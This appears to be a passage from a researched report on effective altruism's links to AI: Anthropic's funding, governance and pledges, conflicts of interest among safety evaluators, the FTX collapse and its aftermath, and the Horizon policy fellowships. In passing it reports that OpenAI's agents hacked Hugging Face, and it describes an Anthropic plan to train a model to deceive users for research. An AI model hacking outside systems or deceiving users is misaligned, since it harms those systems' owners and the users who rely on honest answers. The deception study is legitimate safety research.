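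The claim that effective altruists tried to stop OpenAI's progress has little support. The movement's ideas may have made Toner and McCauley more willing to risk the company, but OpenAI's own rules also required directors to put humanity ahead of investors. The episode ended the strategy behind the 2017 grant. Directors with ties to the movement had the legal power to fire the chief executive, but they could not keep him out once the staff and Microsoft sided with him.

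### Anthropic's founders and first investors

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020. Jaan Tallinn led their $124 million first funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz also invested. In 2022 FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, supplied about $500 million of a $580 million round. (FTX's bankruptcy managers later sold the shares.) FTX therefore provided about 70 percent of the first $704 million Anthropic raised. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time of its listing, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so the first $704 million was half a percent of the total. But few others were offering money at the time. Cari Tuna, Moskovitz's wife, told Forbes India that he invested before it was obvious that AI labs would make money.

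The personal ties go back further. Dario Amodei and his co-founder Jared Kaplan got to know each other as doctoral students on a car ride spent discussing which charities do the most good, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Amodei, co-founder Jack Clark and the philosopher Amanda Askell, who works at Anthropic, have all signed the Giving What We Can pledge. Transformer reports that Askell was once married to William MacAskill, and that Ben Mann, whom it counts as a co-founder, wrote a 2019 blog post called "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist". Karnofsky, now married to Daniela Amodei, joined Anthropic in 2025 and led the 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures its models need.

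The movement was also well represented in Anthropic's governance. The company created a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose members have no financial stake in it and can appoint a majority of its directors. The first five trustees included Christiano; the head of the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism's American operations; a former managing director of GiveWell; and Kanika Bahl, whose charity Evidence Action has received $206 million from Tuna and Moskovitz. The trust now also includes Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve.

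Yet Scribner (2026) points out in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that neither Amodei has identified as an effective altruist. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology," and called effective altruism "a bit of an outdated term". Her brother also distances himself from the movement, but he has promised a tenth of his income to effective charities, and their company started with money from the movement's donors.

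Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. But they are a small minority of the 5,300 people the company now employs, and Anthropic is not an arm of the movement.

### The money promised to charity

Dario Amodei announced the co-founders' 80 percent pledge in January 2026. Transformer valued it at $37.8 billion soon afterwards. At the price of Anthropic's listing in November, it was worth $112 billion, roughly three times as much, because the company's value had risen.

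UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites TechCrunch estimates that employees have also pledged about $23 billion in shares and that Anthropic may add $53 billion. The company gives three shares for each one donated by longer-serving employees and one for each donated by newer employees. Anthropic has separately put 5 percent of its shares, worth about $80 billion, into its own Public Benefit Fund.

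TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of what employees donate will go to groups linked to effective altruism and AI safety. If a tenth of the $76 billion from employees and matching went to AI safety, the field would receive $7.6 billion, more than four times what the main philanthropic funders are likely to give it in 2026. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

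### Conflicts in both directions

These promises give people who fund AI safety a reason to want Anthropic to do well. A donor who holds its shares may also fund groups that criticise the company, test its models or advise officials who might regulate it. Such a donor could be lenient with Anthropic, encourage harsher scrutiny of OpenAI, or favour rules that Anthropic can easily meet. The last of these is close to industry critics' charge of regulatory capture.

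AI companies also have a conflict of interest, because they need outside evaluators to make their safety claims believable. If an evaluator found a new Anthropic model too dangerous to release, the release would be delayed, the share price would fall, and the evaluator's own donors might have less to give. The evaluator's staff could notice this without anyone threatening them.

Anthropic's policy calls for reviewers with no financial interest in the company, but Karnofsky acknowledged on LessWrong that the company's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher, told Transformer that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks, and that AI companies would find it hard to resist competitive pressure unless the whole industry is held accountable.

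AI research groups differ in how they handle money from AI companies and their staff. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, refuses money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major risk decisions. Read literally, this policy allows gifts from most of Anthropic's staff, but METR told Transformer that its restrictions are much tighter in practice. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. In March 2026, the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on gifts from AI companies' employees.

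It is unclear whether these ties have changed what donors and evaluators do. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, says Coefficient Giving won't fund her because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. She may be right about the motive, but a funder can turn down a protest group for other reasons. There is also evidence against her view. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reposts a New York Times story in which Moskovitz, once a nonvoting observer on Anthropic's board, says that he and Tuna invested "to promote safety, not racing" and that Anthropic should slow down. And METR, an evaluator, recently supported the company's critics by reporting that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

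Open disputes like these are easy to check, but a bias in which groups get started would be much harder to see, because an organisation that nobody funds leaves no record of what it would have said.

The conflict of interest is different with OpenAI. Tuna and Moskovitz own no part of the company, so they do not profit from its success. But Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, depends heavily on Coefficient. Coefficient's main donors, Tuna and Moskovitz, invested in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor. Nobody has produced evidence that this affected Redwood's work, but OpenAI could easily cite it as a source of bias if it disliked the findings.

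### What the safeguards leave unsolved

In early 2025 Tuna and Moskovitz moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit vehicle. Forbes India valued the stake at about $500 million in mid-November 2025, and by the time of the listing it was worth billions. Tuna said the couple wanted to put any large return back into philanthropy and "dispel any perception of conflict of interest".

The move cost them a great deal, and they will not get richer by selling the shares. They still have an interest in the price, since a higher price gives the nonprofit more to spend on causes they care about. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, so outsiders cannot check who controls it, when it may sell, or whether the proceeds will go to groups that judge Anthropic.

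Coefficient's newer rule is stricter. It sometimes invests in for-profit companies that work on AI safety or pandemic prevention, and in October 2026 it promised to donate any shares it receives this way to a malaria charity. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) explains that the charity will get the shares immediately, so by default neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures keeps a financial interest. The charity is a good choice because it has no role in AI policy. But the promise covers only future equity, not the couple's existing Anthropic stake.

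It also does not cover donations from Anthropic's staff. Smith calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects it to be one of the two main channels for donations from the new AI fortunes. If those executives give through Coefficient, its budget will rise and fall with Anthropic's share price even if it owns no shares. Personal ties also remain. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that many of its staff are close to organisations that benefit from its grants, and says it aims to handle these conflicts openly and fairly.

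Publishing the name of the nonprofit and a schedule for selling its shares would be an easy improvement. Evaluators would benefit more from a pooled fund whose donors could not choose or drop the recipients. Neither change would do much about shared beliefs, because many of the people who evaluate Anthropic have the same worldview as its staff and would keep it even if donors sold all their shares.

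### Did the movement speed up AI?

The Economist argues in an editorial in Hindustan Times that effective altruists helped start OpenAI and Anthropic so that people who understood AI's dangers would control it, and that they "probably accelerated" the technology by adding competitors. The argument is much stronger for Anthropic than for OpenAI.

OpenAI already existed when it received the 2017 grant, and its backers had announced pledges of $1 billion. People with ties to the movement made a larger difference through their research. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) describes Amodei as the pioneer of OpenAI's GPT-3 project, which led to ChatGPT. In 2020 Kaplan, Amodei and colleagues showed that language models improve predictably with more data and computing power, which gave companies a reason to spend billions on larger ones. It is hard to blame the movement for all of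 this, since talented physicists excited by AI would probably have worked on it anyway.

Donors whose self-description or giving linked them to effective altruism supplied most of Anthropic's first $700 million, before the company had a product. Without them, the founders might have raised less, started later or stayed at larger companies. Their funding led to a third strong competitor alongside OpenAI and Google, and such competitors push each other to move faster.

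Anthropic did not start the public race. It trained its first Claude model in spring 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid speeding up the field, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. But Anthropic's recent conduct has made the accusation that it is fueling the race easier to believe. Mowshowitz reads its share prospectus as a plan to use AI to build better AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to rivals if it fails to do so.

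Its defenders reply that powerful AI was coming anyway, so some of the leading developers should be people who fear it. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* reports that in 2023 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, was planning to train a version of Claude to deceive its users, to learn whether standard training would remove the deception. An outside group without access to a capable model could not easily run that experiment. A leading company's warnings can also carry more weight. After a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September 2026 and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026).

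The defence also assumes that safety-minded leaders will hold back even when doing so is against their interests, and the evidence for this is mixed. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to pace the training and release of AI systems for as long as safety requires. Mowshowitz found that the prospectus commits Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, but that the rest of its plan for a slowdown depends on other companies joining in. NDTV's *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard* objects that the need to stay ahead of less careful rivals can justify almost any speed. A company may lose its influence by slowing down alone, but it is hard to distinguish from its competitors if it never does so.

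Outsiders cannot easily force the issue either. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that the seven founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on major matters. They can also dissolve the Long-Term Benefit Trust if all seven agree and a majority of voting shareholders support them, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). This protects the founders from investors who want faster growth, but gives much less protection to anyone who thinks the founders themselves are moving too fast.

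The movement probably brought powerful AI somewhat closer, mainly by helping Anthropic get started. Nobody knows by how much, and Google and OpenAI would have kept going anyway. Karnofsky accepts that faster progress, all else equal, leaves less time to prepare. Whether helping Anthropic was worth it depends on how much safer AI becomes because the company exists. Its safety research is a real benefit, but the larger benefit was supposed to be that Anthropic would show restraint when a model is both profitable and dangerous, and some of the movement's own donors now doubt that it will.

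## What did the FTX collapse do to the movement's money and reputation?

When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, effective altruism lost its second-largest source of money and its most famous supporter, Sam Bankman-Fried, who had stolen FTX customers' money. Other donors have since replaced the lost funding several times over. The movement's reputation has recovered more slowly, and many people with ties to effective altruism now avoid the name.

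### Earning to give

Earning to give means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. William MacAskill and 80,000 Hours promoted the idea in the early 2010s. They argued that a charity that misses out on one good applicant usually hires another who is nearly as good, so the applicant contributes only the difference between them. But a trader who gives away half of their pay has probably taken the job from someone who would have given away very little. At $5,000 per life saved, a trader who donates $100,000 a year to buy bednets saves 20 lives annually, which few aid workers could match.

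80,000 Hours became less enthusiastic about earning to give long before FTX failed. By 2015 MacAskill thought only about 15 percent of the people it advised should earn to give in the long term, because the organisations he knew needed skilled staff more than money.

MacAskill had explained the idea over lunch to Sam Bankman-Fried, then a student at MIT. Bankman-Fried joined the trading firm Jane Street and gave away about half of his salary. In 2017 he worked briefly for the Centre for Effective Altruism, then left to start Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm. He founded FTX two years later. Before the bankruptcy he had an estimated fortune of $24 billion, according to HeadTopics' *Sam Bankman-Fried Missed $35 Billion Anthropic Windfall After FTX Sold Stake*, and he said he would give nearly all of it away. 80,000 Hours featured him on its website as a success story.

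Fortunes in finance are so unequal that one person can have more to give than everyone else who followed the same advice combined. In 2021 Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to the movement's causes, more than a third of it from FTX's founders. The founders' share was mostly the paper value of a young company and of tokens the company had created.

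### The FTX Future Fund

Bankman-Fried's foundation launched the Future Fund at the end of February 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects. The fund planned to give at least $100 million that year and possibly up to $1 billion, according to Blockworks' *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M*. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who had worked at Open Philanthropy, ran the foundation, and MacAskill was an unpaid adviser to the fund.

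By late June the FTX Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million:

| Area | Grants | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Effective altruism itself | 61 | $34 million |
| Biological risks and recovery from catastrophe | 30 | $30 million |
| Artificial intelligence | 76 | $20 million |
| "Empowering exceptional people" | 18 | $10 million |
| Everything else | 77 | About $38 million |

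AI received more grants than any other area but only 15 percent of the money. The largest AI grant the fund described was $5 million to Ought, which was building a research assistant based on a language model. The mathematician Lionel Levine and colleagues at Cornell received $1.5 million for alignment theory. The Federation of American Scientists received $1 million to employ two people for three years on AI policy and skilled immigration. Up to $490,000 went to a summer course in machine-learning safety. The fund also provided $100,000 in prizes for criticism of effective altruism.

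The FTX Future Fund's main experiment was regranting, which meant giving other people budgets and letting them pick the recipients. The program began with 21 regrantors, according to *Announcing the Future Fund's regranting program*, and soon had more than 100, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars. Staff checked each proposal for possible harms and conflicts of interest and usually replied within 72 hours. One regrantor read a paper by a Berkeley law student, Braden Leach, and recommended paying him to work on biosecurity. The fund approved the grant within a day, in time for him to turn down a law firm's offer.

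The fund's staff preferred regranting to their other methods because it found people they had never heard of and took little of their time. But by June, over half of the regrantors had made no grants. Regranting had distributed about $31 million, while the staff had given away $73 million in 25 grants. An open call drew more than 1,700 applications, and the fund accepted 4 percent of them.

By September the fund had committed about $160 million. McAleese counted $32 million for AI safety, which would be about a fifth of the total. Almost half of the grants in the June update were for less than $50,000, many of them to students and people changing careers. These recipients had no reserves to fall back on if a payment didn't arrive or someone asked for the money back.

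### Bankman-Fried's election spending

Bankman-Fried publicly gave about $40 million in the 2022 election cycle, mostly to Democrats and groups supporting them. His super PAC, Protect Our Future, said it backed candidates who would work to prevent the next pandemic.

Protect Our Future spent more than $10 million, the most it spent on any candidate, supporting Carrick Flynn in the Democratic primary for a new House seat in Oregon. That was an extraordinary sum for a House primary, and local Democrats asked why a cryptocurrency billionaire in the Bahamas cared so much about their district. Flynn had worked on AI policy at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and many effective altruists donated to his campaign or volunteered for it. In May 2022 he finished a distant second to Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, with under a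 fifth of the vote.

The super PAC did better with Lucy McBath in Georgia and Jasmine Crockett in Texas, who both won but were already strong candidates. Oregon is better evidence of what the money could do alone, because Flynn was almost unknown when he entered the race. The spending there made him better known but also caused a backlash.

Much of the spending was illegal. Prosecutors said Bankman-Fried had used more than $100 million of stolen customer money for political donations. AP (2026) reported that the appeals court also listed political contributions among the things he bought with customers' funds. According to prosecutors, some of the money went through colleagues who gave to Democrats or Republicans under their own names, so anyone reading the public filings in 2022 would have badly underestimated how much he was giving and missed some of the recipients.

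### November 2022

FTX had moved billions of dollars of customer deposits to Alameda, while its customers thought the exchange was still holding the money. Alameda had spent or lost much of it and held a large part of its remaining assets in FTT, a token that FTX had issued. If the price of FTT fell, Alameda could not repay FTX, and FTX could not repay its customers.

- 2 November: the news site CoinDesk published details of Alameda's balance sheet, showing how much of it was FTT.
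- 6 November: Changpeng Zhao, the head of the rival exchange Binance, said Binance would sell its FTT. The price fell, and customers tried to withdraw about $6 billion in three days.
- 8 November: FTX stopped paying out. Binance agreed tentatively to buy it, then backed out the next day after looking at its books.
- 10 November: the Future Fund's whole team resigned.
- 11 November: FTX filed for bankruptcy and Bankman-Fried gave up control.

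The FTX Future Fund's team wrote in their resignation letter that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor" (Fortune, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, 2022). Some researchers at leading universities never received money they had planned around. Others had received it and were trying to return it before a court could order them to, according to a summary of Reuters reporting by ABI, an association of bankruptcy professionals. Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees to apply to it for funding instead. It also temporarily paused most new commitments to longtermist causes because it could now expect far more requests.

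A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried in November 2023 of two counts of fraud and five of conspiracy, and in March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Kaplan put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders. Bankman-Fried appealed, arguing that Kaplan had stopped him from showing that FTX had enough assets to repay everyone. The appeals court rejected this in June 2026 because, as The Spokesman-Review's *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction* explains, the fraud was complete as soon as he transferred customers' money to Alameda, even if he sincerely meant to return it. By then he had asked President Trump for a pardon, and in September he petitioned the Supreme Court.

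### How a bankrupt company takes back gifts

A gift from an insolvent company comes at its creditors' expense. American law therefore lets the managers of the bankrupt estate recover money the company gave away in the two years before it filed, and state laws can extend that period. They can demand the return of any payment the company made in order to defraud its creditors. They can also recover a payment if the company was insolvent and got too little in return. Someone who sold FTX a building at a fair price, in good faith, has a defence. A charity usually has a weaker one, since it gave FTX nothing of comparable value, and its honesty doesn't change that. (The law protects some ordinary donations, but the protection is for gifts by individuals, not companies.)

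Effective Ventures, the pair of British and American charities that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, made the largest known repayment by the movement's own institutions. It paid FTX's bankruptcy estate $26,786,503, all that it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022, according to its *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV*. The American charity paid about $22.5 million of this, and the British charity paid the other $4.2 million. Cameron (2023) reported the American settlement in *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations* when FTX asked the court to approve it. Effective Ventures did not use other donors' gifts to pay unless those donors had agreed.

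The estate also pursued the Center for AI Safety, the San Francisco group that organised a well-known 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In October 2023 the estate asked the court to make the center hand over records of $6.5 million that FTX had paid it between May and September 2022.

For most smaller grantees, the risk of being sued by the estate ended in November 2024, when its two-year deadline expired, apparently without an extension. According to a forum post, *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, recipients should now be safe unless the estate had already filed a complaint against them or they had signed an agreement to extend the deadline. Until then, a student with a $20,000 grant had to decide whether to spend the money, save it for legal fees or return it.

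Ross Rheingans-Yoo, a former FTX employee, is still in a dispute with the FTX estate over $650,000 of bonus pay, which he wants to go to 1Day Sooner, a nonprofit with ties to effective altruism. A bankruptcy judge sided with him in January 2026, and the estate appealed, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Trust to Appeal Over Ex-Employee’s Donation of Bonus Pay* (2026). Unlike a grantee, he is owed the money for work he did for the company.

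### The Anthropic shares

FTX's best investment was its $500 million stake in Anthropic, which the estate sold in 2024 for about $1.34 billion, nearly 2.7 times what FTX had paid. The first of two sales brought in $884 million, according to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*. A fund tied to the Abu Dhabi government paid nearly $500 million of that, and Jane Street, Bankman-Fried's old employer, paid almost $100 million. Two months later the estate sold the remaining 15 million shares at $30 each for just over $452 million, according to crypto.news' *FTX sells remaining Anthropic shares for $452m*.

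The money from the Anthropic shares went to FTX's creditors, and none of it went to charity. Claims Journal's *FTX Cleared to Repay Billions in Settlements After Bankruptcy Plan OK* (2024) puts the total available for repayment at $14.7–16.5 billion, so the shares supplied 8 or 9 percent of it. The total was enough to pay customers at least 118 percent of their accounts' value, but the bankruptcy plan measured that value at the low cryptocurrency prices of November 2022. A customer who had owned a bitcoin therefore received far less than the price of a bitcoin in 2024.

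The stake would have been worth roughly $37 billion at Anthropic's listing price in November 2026, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic’s $81 Billion IPO Is the Biggest Ever*. That is nearly 28 times what the estate sold it for, and well above Forbes India's estimate of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's entire fortune a year earlier. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*, writes that the 2024 buyers got the shares at fire-sale prices. If Jane Street kept all of its shares, they would have been worth about $2.8 billion at the listing price.

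Bankman-Fried cites the investment as evidence that FTX could have paid everyone. But customers wanted their money in November 2022, when no one would have paid close to $37 billion for those shares, and they had never agreed to invest in an AI company. Kaplan compared him to a thief who takes the loot to Las Vegas and wins. The estate's managers were right to sell, even though the price looks terrible now, because holding the shares for two more years would have meant gambling with customers' money again.

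### What the movement's leaders knew

Time magazine reported in March 2023 that people who had worked with Bankman-Fried at Alameda warned the movement's leaders, including MacAskill and Beckstead, about him years before FTX failed. Several of Alameda's early managers had left in 2018 after falling out with him. They accused him of lying, keeping poor records and refusing ordinary business controls. None of them told Time they had foreseen a crime on this scale.

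In March 2022, MacAskill offered to introduce Bankman-Fried to Elon Musk, who was considering buying Twitter. When Musk asked whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, MacAskill replied, "Very much so," in messages that later came out in court. After the collapse, MacAskill said that he had known nothing about the fraud and that he was furious with Bankman-Fried.

Two inquiries followed the collapse. For one, Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz, which conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. Mintz found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the criminal fraud. Effective Ventures published no further details, citing confidentiality and legal privilege, but acknowledged that knowledge of the fraud was not the only concern.

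The Charity Commission, the British regulator, concluded in its *Charity Inquiry* (2024) that the trustees had acted quickly and diligently once FTX failed. Before that, the charity's controls had been weak. Two of its trustees also held positions with FTX's foundation or the Future Fund, and it was sometimes unclear which organization they were acting for. The charity began requiring new trustees to disclose possible conflicts of interest only in October 2022, a month before the bankruptcy, and had no dedicated finance team until that year. Both trustees resigned during the inquiry, which found no evidence that either had acted against the charity's interests.

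Rebecca Kagan, who had resigned from the American charity's board, said publicly in 2024 that some leaders had ignored warning signs, promoted Bankman-Fried as a good person, and then shown little interest in an investigation or reform. Neither inquiry resolves her complaint, which was about judgement. Mintz reported on knowledge of a crime, and the regulator reported on how one charity was run.

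The leaders' best defence is that professional investors with more access to FTX's accounts also missed the fraud. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that they should have discovered it, since outsiders rarely have the evidence to prove a fraud. It is a weak defence of their decision to vouch for Bankman-Fried, because several of his former colleagues had called him dishonest. Those warnings, which investors had mostly not heard, were reason enough not to make him the face of the movement.

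### Does maximising invite fraud?

Some critics blame the philosophy itself. They argue that if the right act is the one that does the most good, stealing from cryptocurrency traders to prevent pandemics or save the world from AI can look like a duty.

Bankman-Fried's own statements gave critics plenty of material. Most people would refuse to stake everything they own on a coin toss, because losing their home would hurt them more than gaining a second one would help. He argued that a donor has much less reason for caution, since the world's problems are so large that the second billion dollars does nearly as much good as the first. In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked whether he would play, and keep playing, a game with a 51 percent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 percent chance of destroying this one, and Bankman-Fried said yes, with some caveats.

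One round of that game has an expected value of 1.02 Earths, so someone who cares only about expected value should accept it, and every later round too. After ten rounds the expected value is about 1.22 Earths, but the chance that anything is left is 0.51 to the tenth power, or about one in 840. The expected value is that high only because the player would have 1,024 Earths in that unlikely case. A company that keeps taking bets like this will almost certainly fail eventually.

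At Sam Bankman-Fried's trial, Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda and dated him, testified that he thought rules like "don't lie" and "don't steal" had no place in his utilitarian view of ethics. Her testimony is direct evidence for the critics, though she had pleaded guilty and was hoping for a lighter sentence.

The movement's leaders replied that they had always condemned harmful means, and could point to texts from before the collapse. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, published in August 2022, argues that calculations that seem to justify harming people for a good result are almost never correct in practice. In September 2022, two months before the bankruptcy, Holden Karnofsky wrote that effective altruism is about maximising, which is dangerous when people are so unsure what they are maximising. He thought moderation and common sense protected most members from this danger.

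One can also answer the critics on their own terms, because a proper calculation would have included the customers' losses, the chance of getting caught and the damage to every cause that carried his name, and would have ruled out the fraud. Kaplan made a similar point at the sentencing when he called it "a very bad bet about the likelihood of getting caught". But such a calculation only deters people who estimate the odds honestly. Someone who stands to gain billions is badly placed to judge his own chances of exposure, which is why most moral traditions forbid theft outright.

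Effective altruist philosophy was probably neither necessary nor sufficient for Bankman-Fried's fraud, since plenty of financiers have committed fraud without any interest in philosophy, and thousands of people took the advice to earn to give without stealing anything. Days after the bankruptcy, he told a Vox reporter that much of his talk about ethics had been a front, though his record makes it hard to know whether to believe him. But the philosophy did make him sound admirable when he described a reckless attitude to risk, and people who had written warnings against that attitude kept accepting his money.

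### Measuring the damage

The FTX collapse directly cost AI safety a modest amount of cash and a donor about two-thirds the size of Open Philanthropy. Losing the prospect of a billion dollars a year was worse, because people had started organisations and changed careers expecting that money. By August 2026, Coefficient Giving could commit more than twice as much to AI safety in one month as the Future Fund committed to all causes in its lifetime. AI safety funding now comes from several more donors than in 2021, though much of it still depends on the value of a few technology companies.

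The collapse hurt members' morale more than it hurt the movement's budgets. The research group Rethink Priorities surveyed members in December 2022 and found that their satisfaction with the movement had dropped by half a point to one point on a ten-point scale. Most still trusted its organisations, but over 30 percent had lost substantial trust in its public figures or leaders. The true fall was probably larger, because anyone who had already left in disgust was unlikely to fill in the survey.

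Opinion polls of the general public are less useful, because most people had no prior opinion of effective altruism. Earlier in 2022, Rethink Priorities had used a strict test to estimate that under 3 percent of American adults knew what it was. Many of the others presumably first heard of it in stories about a fraud. The damage was concentrated among people who follow the news closely, such as journalists, officials and investors, whom AI policy groups have to persuade. When OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman a year later, a connection to effective altruism was enough to make them look suspect.

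Pledge totals and conference attendance are imperfect measures of how the collapse affected support for the movement. About 10,000 people had signed Giving What We Can's 10 percent pledge by 2025, more than before the collapse, but this is a running total, which keeps rising even when fewer people join each year. Attendance at the movement's EA Global conferences depends on budgets as well as enthusiasm, and after FTX failed the organisers cut travel grants and raised ticket prices.

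AFP reports that the movement grew steadily until 2022 and then had several difficult years. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told the agency in November 2026 that "we're on an up right now", and pointed to attendance at the October conference in New York. He has an obvious interest in claiming a recovery, but the growth in funding makes the claim believable. The anger of the movement's opponents in the Trump administration also supports it, since they would be unlikely to bother with a group in terminal decline.

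The collapse also changed how the movement is organised. When it settled with the estate, Effective Ventures announced that it would spin off the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can and its other projects as separate legal entities over one to two years. Sharing a legal entity had made it easy to start projects, but it also meant that one donor's crime put all of them at risk, including those that had taken no money from him.

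### Dropping the name

In November 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving, explaining that it had grown from advising one couple to managing funds that many donors can contribute to.

Open Philanthropy's old name never mentioned effective altruism, which weakens the criticism that it changed its name to escape a tainted brand. The change came three years after FTX failed, and the organisation announced it to the press. The stated reason also fits its behaviour, since it has been raising much more from donors other than Good Ventures. A better criticism is that "open" once stood partly for a promise to share its reasoning with the public, and the organisation has dropped the word while not publishing all its grants. Whatever the motive, the new name makes it harder for a casual reader to connect today's grants with a decade of news stories about Open Philanthropy.

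Some individuals distance themselves from effective altruism. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, credits 80,000 Hours with steering him towards the field and has run an organisation with money from both Open Philanthropy and FTX, but he says he is not an advocate of effective altruism. Dario and Daniela Amodei also keep their distance from the label. Such denials may well be sincere, since Hendrycks can think that AI is dangerous without accepting the movement's views on charity. After 2022, anyone also had good reason to avoid a label associated with Bankman-Fried.

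Someone conceals a tie when they hide it from an audience that would want to know about it. Declining a label isn't concealment if the person is open about who pays them and where they used to work. It becomes misleading when the denial is offered as an answer to a question about money. An official who asks a think tank whether it is part of effective altruism usually wants to know who funds it and whether the funder has a view on the bill in question, and "we don't identify with that term" answers neither question.

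Opponents now use the effective altruist label as an accusation, so a young policy researcher has more to lose by accepting it. Yet each person who drops the label gives critics another example of supposed secrecy. Robinson, by contrast, favours openness. He told AFP that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misinterpret them, and that it should use the current attention to explain itself better.

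## How do funded fellows and think tanks reach government?

Congress and the federal agencies employ few people who understand advanced AI. Funders can help fill that gap by paying for experts to work in government offices, or by paying think tanks for the analysis and draft rules that officials have no time to write. Coefficient Giving did both under its old name, Open Philanthropy. Its best-documented effort to place experts in government is its funding of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit that pays AI and biotechnology specialists to work in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks.

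### How Horizon began

Horizon started as a programme inside its funder. In January 2022 Open Philanthropy (2022) recommended $2,869,940 for a Technology Policy Fellowship, which supported 15 fellows and some of their host organisations. Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist, ran it as a consultant. He had spent a few months as a contractor at OpenAI, then helped launch Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). While hiring there, he met many technical people with no policy experience and had almost nowhere to send them for training, he said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023).

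The first announcement, *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*, said openly that the fellowship was meant to enlarge the community working on both US policy and Open Philanthropy's "longtermism-motivated work". A programme document from August 2022 said the programme would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also valued ideological diversity and required no particular worldview. Horizon's later web page left this out, and Zwetsloot says Horizon does not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI. But the movement's job board advertised the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under global catastrophic risks, so people who worry about those risks are probably more likely to apply.

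Good Ventures is by far Horizon's largest donor, although Horizon now describes its donors as many and ideologically varied. In 2023 Good Ventures gave it $11.8 million. That was about 99 percent of the year's gifts listed in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which may miss individual donors. The year before, $6.5 million came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on money from donors it does not have to name. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent organisation, so the 2023 gift could have covered more than four such years. Horizon depends heavily on one source, though a group with several years' money in the bank can also risk displeasing its donor.

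### Selection, pay and placement

Applicants for the 2027 Horizon fellowship answered written questions and faced interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Fellows train part-time, mostly online, from January to March, learning how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo. In April and May, they approach possible hosts, and Horizon provides introductions and interview practice. Most receive several offers and pick one. Horizon then pays them to work full-time for that host for up to two years.

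Horizon also launched a faster programme in 2026, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, for people who can immediately start work on AI security in the executive branch. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) lists its pay.

| Level | Usual experience | Base pay | Where they work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | Under 3 years, no PhD | $78,000 | Think tanks only |
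| Fellow | 3 years or more, or a PhD | $130,000 | Agencies, Congress or think tanks |
| Senior fellow | 12 years or more | $190,000 and up | The same, in more senior roles |
| Rapid response fellow | 2–6 years or more | $170,000–200,000 and up | Executive branch |
| Rapid response senior fellow | 10–15 years or more | $250,000 and up | Executive branch |

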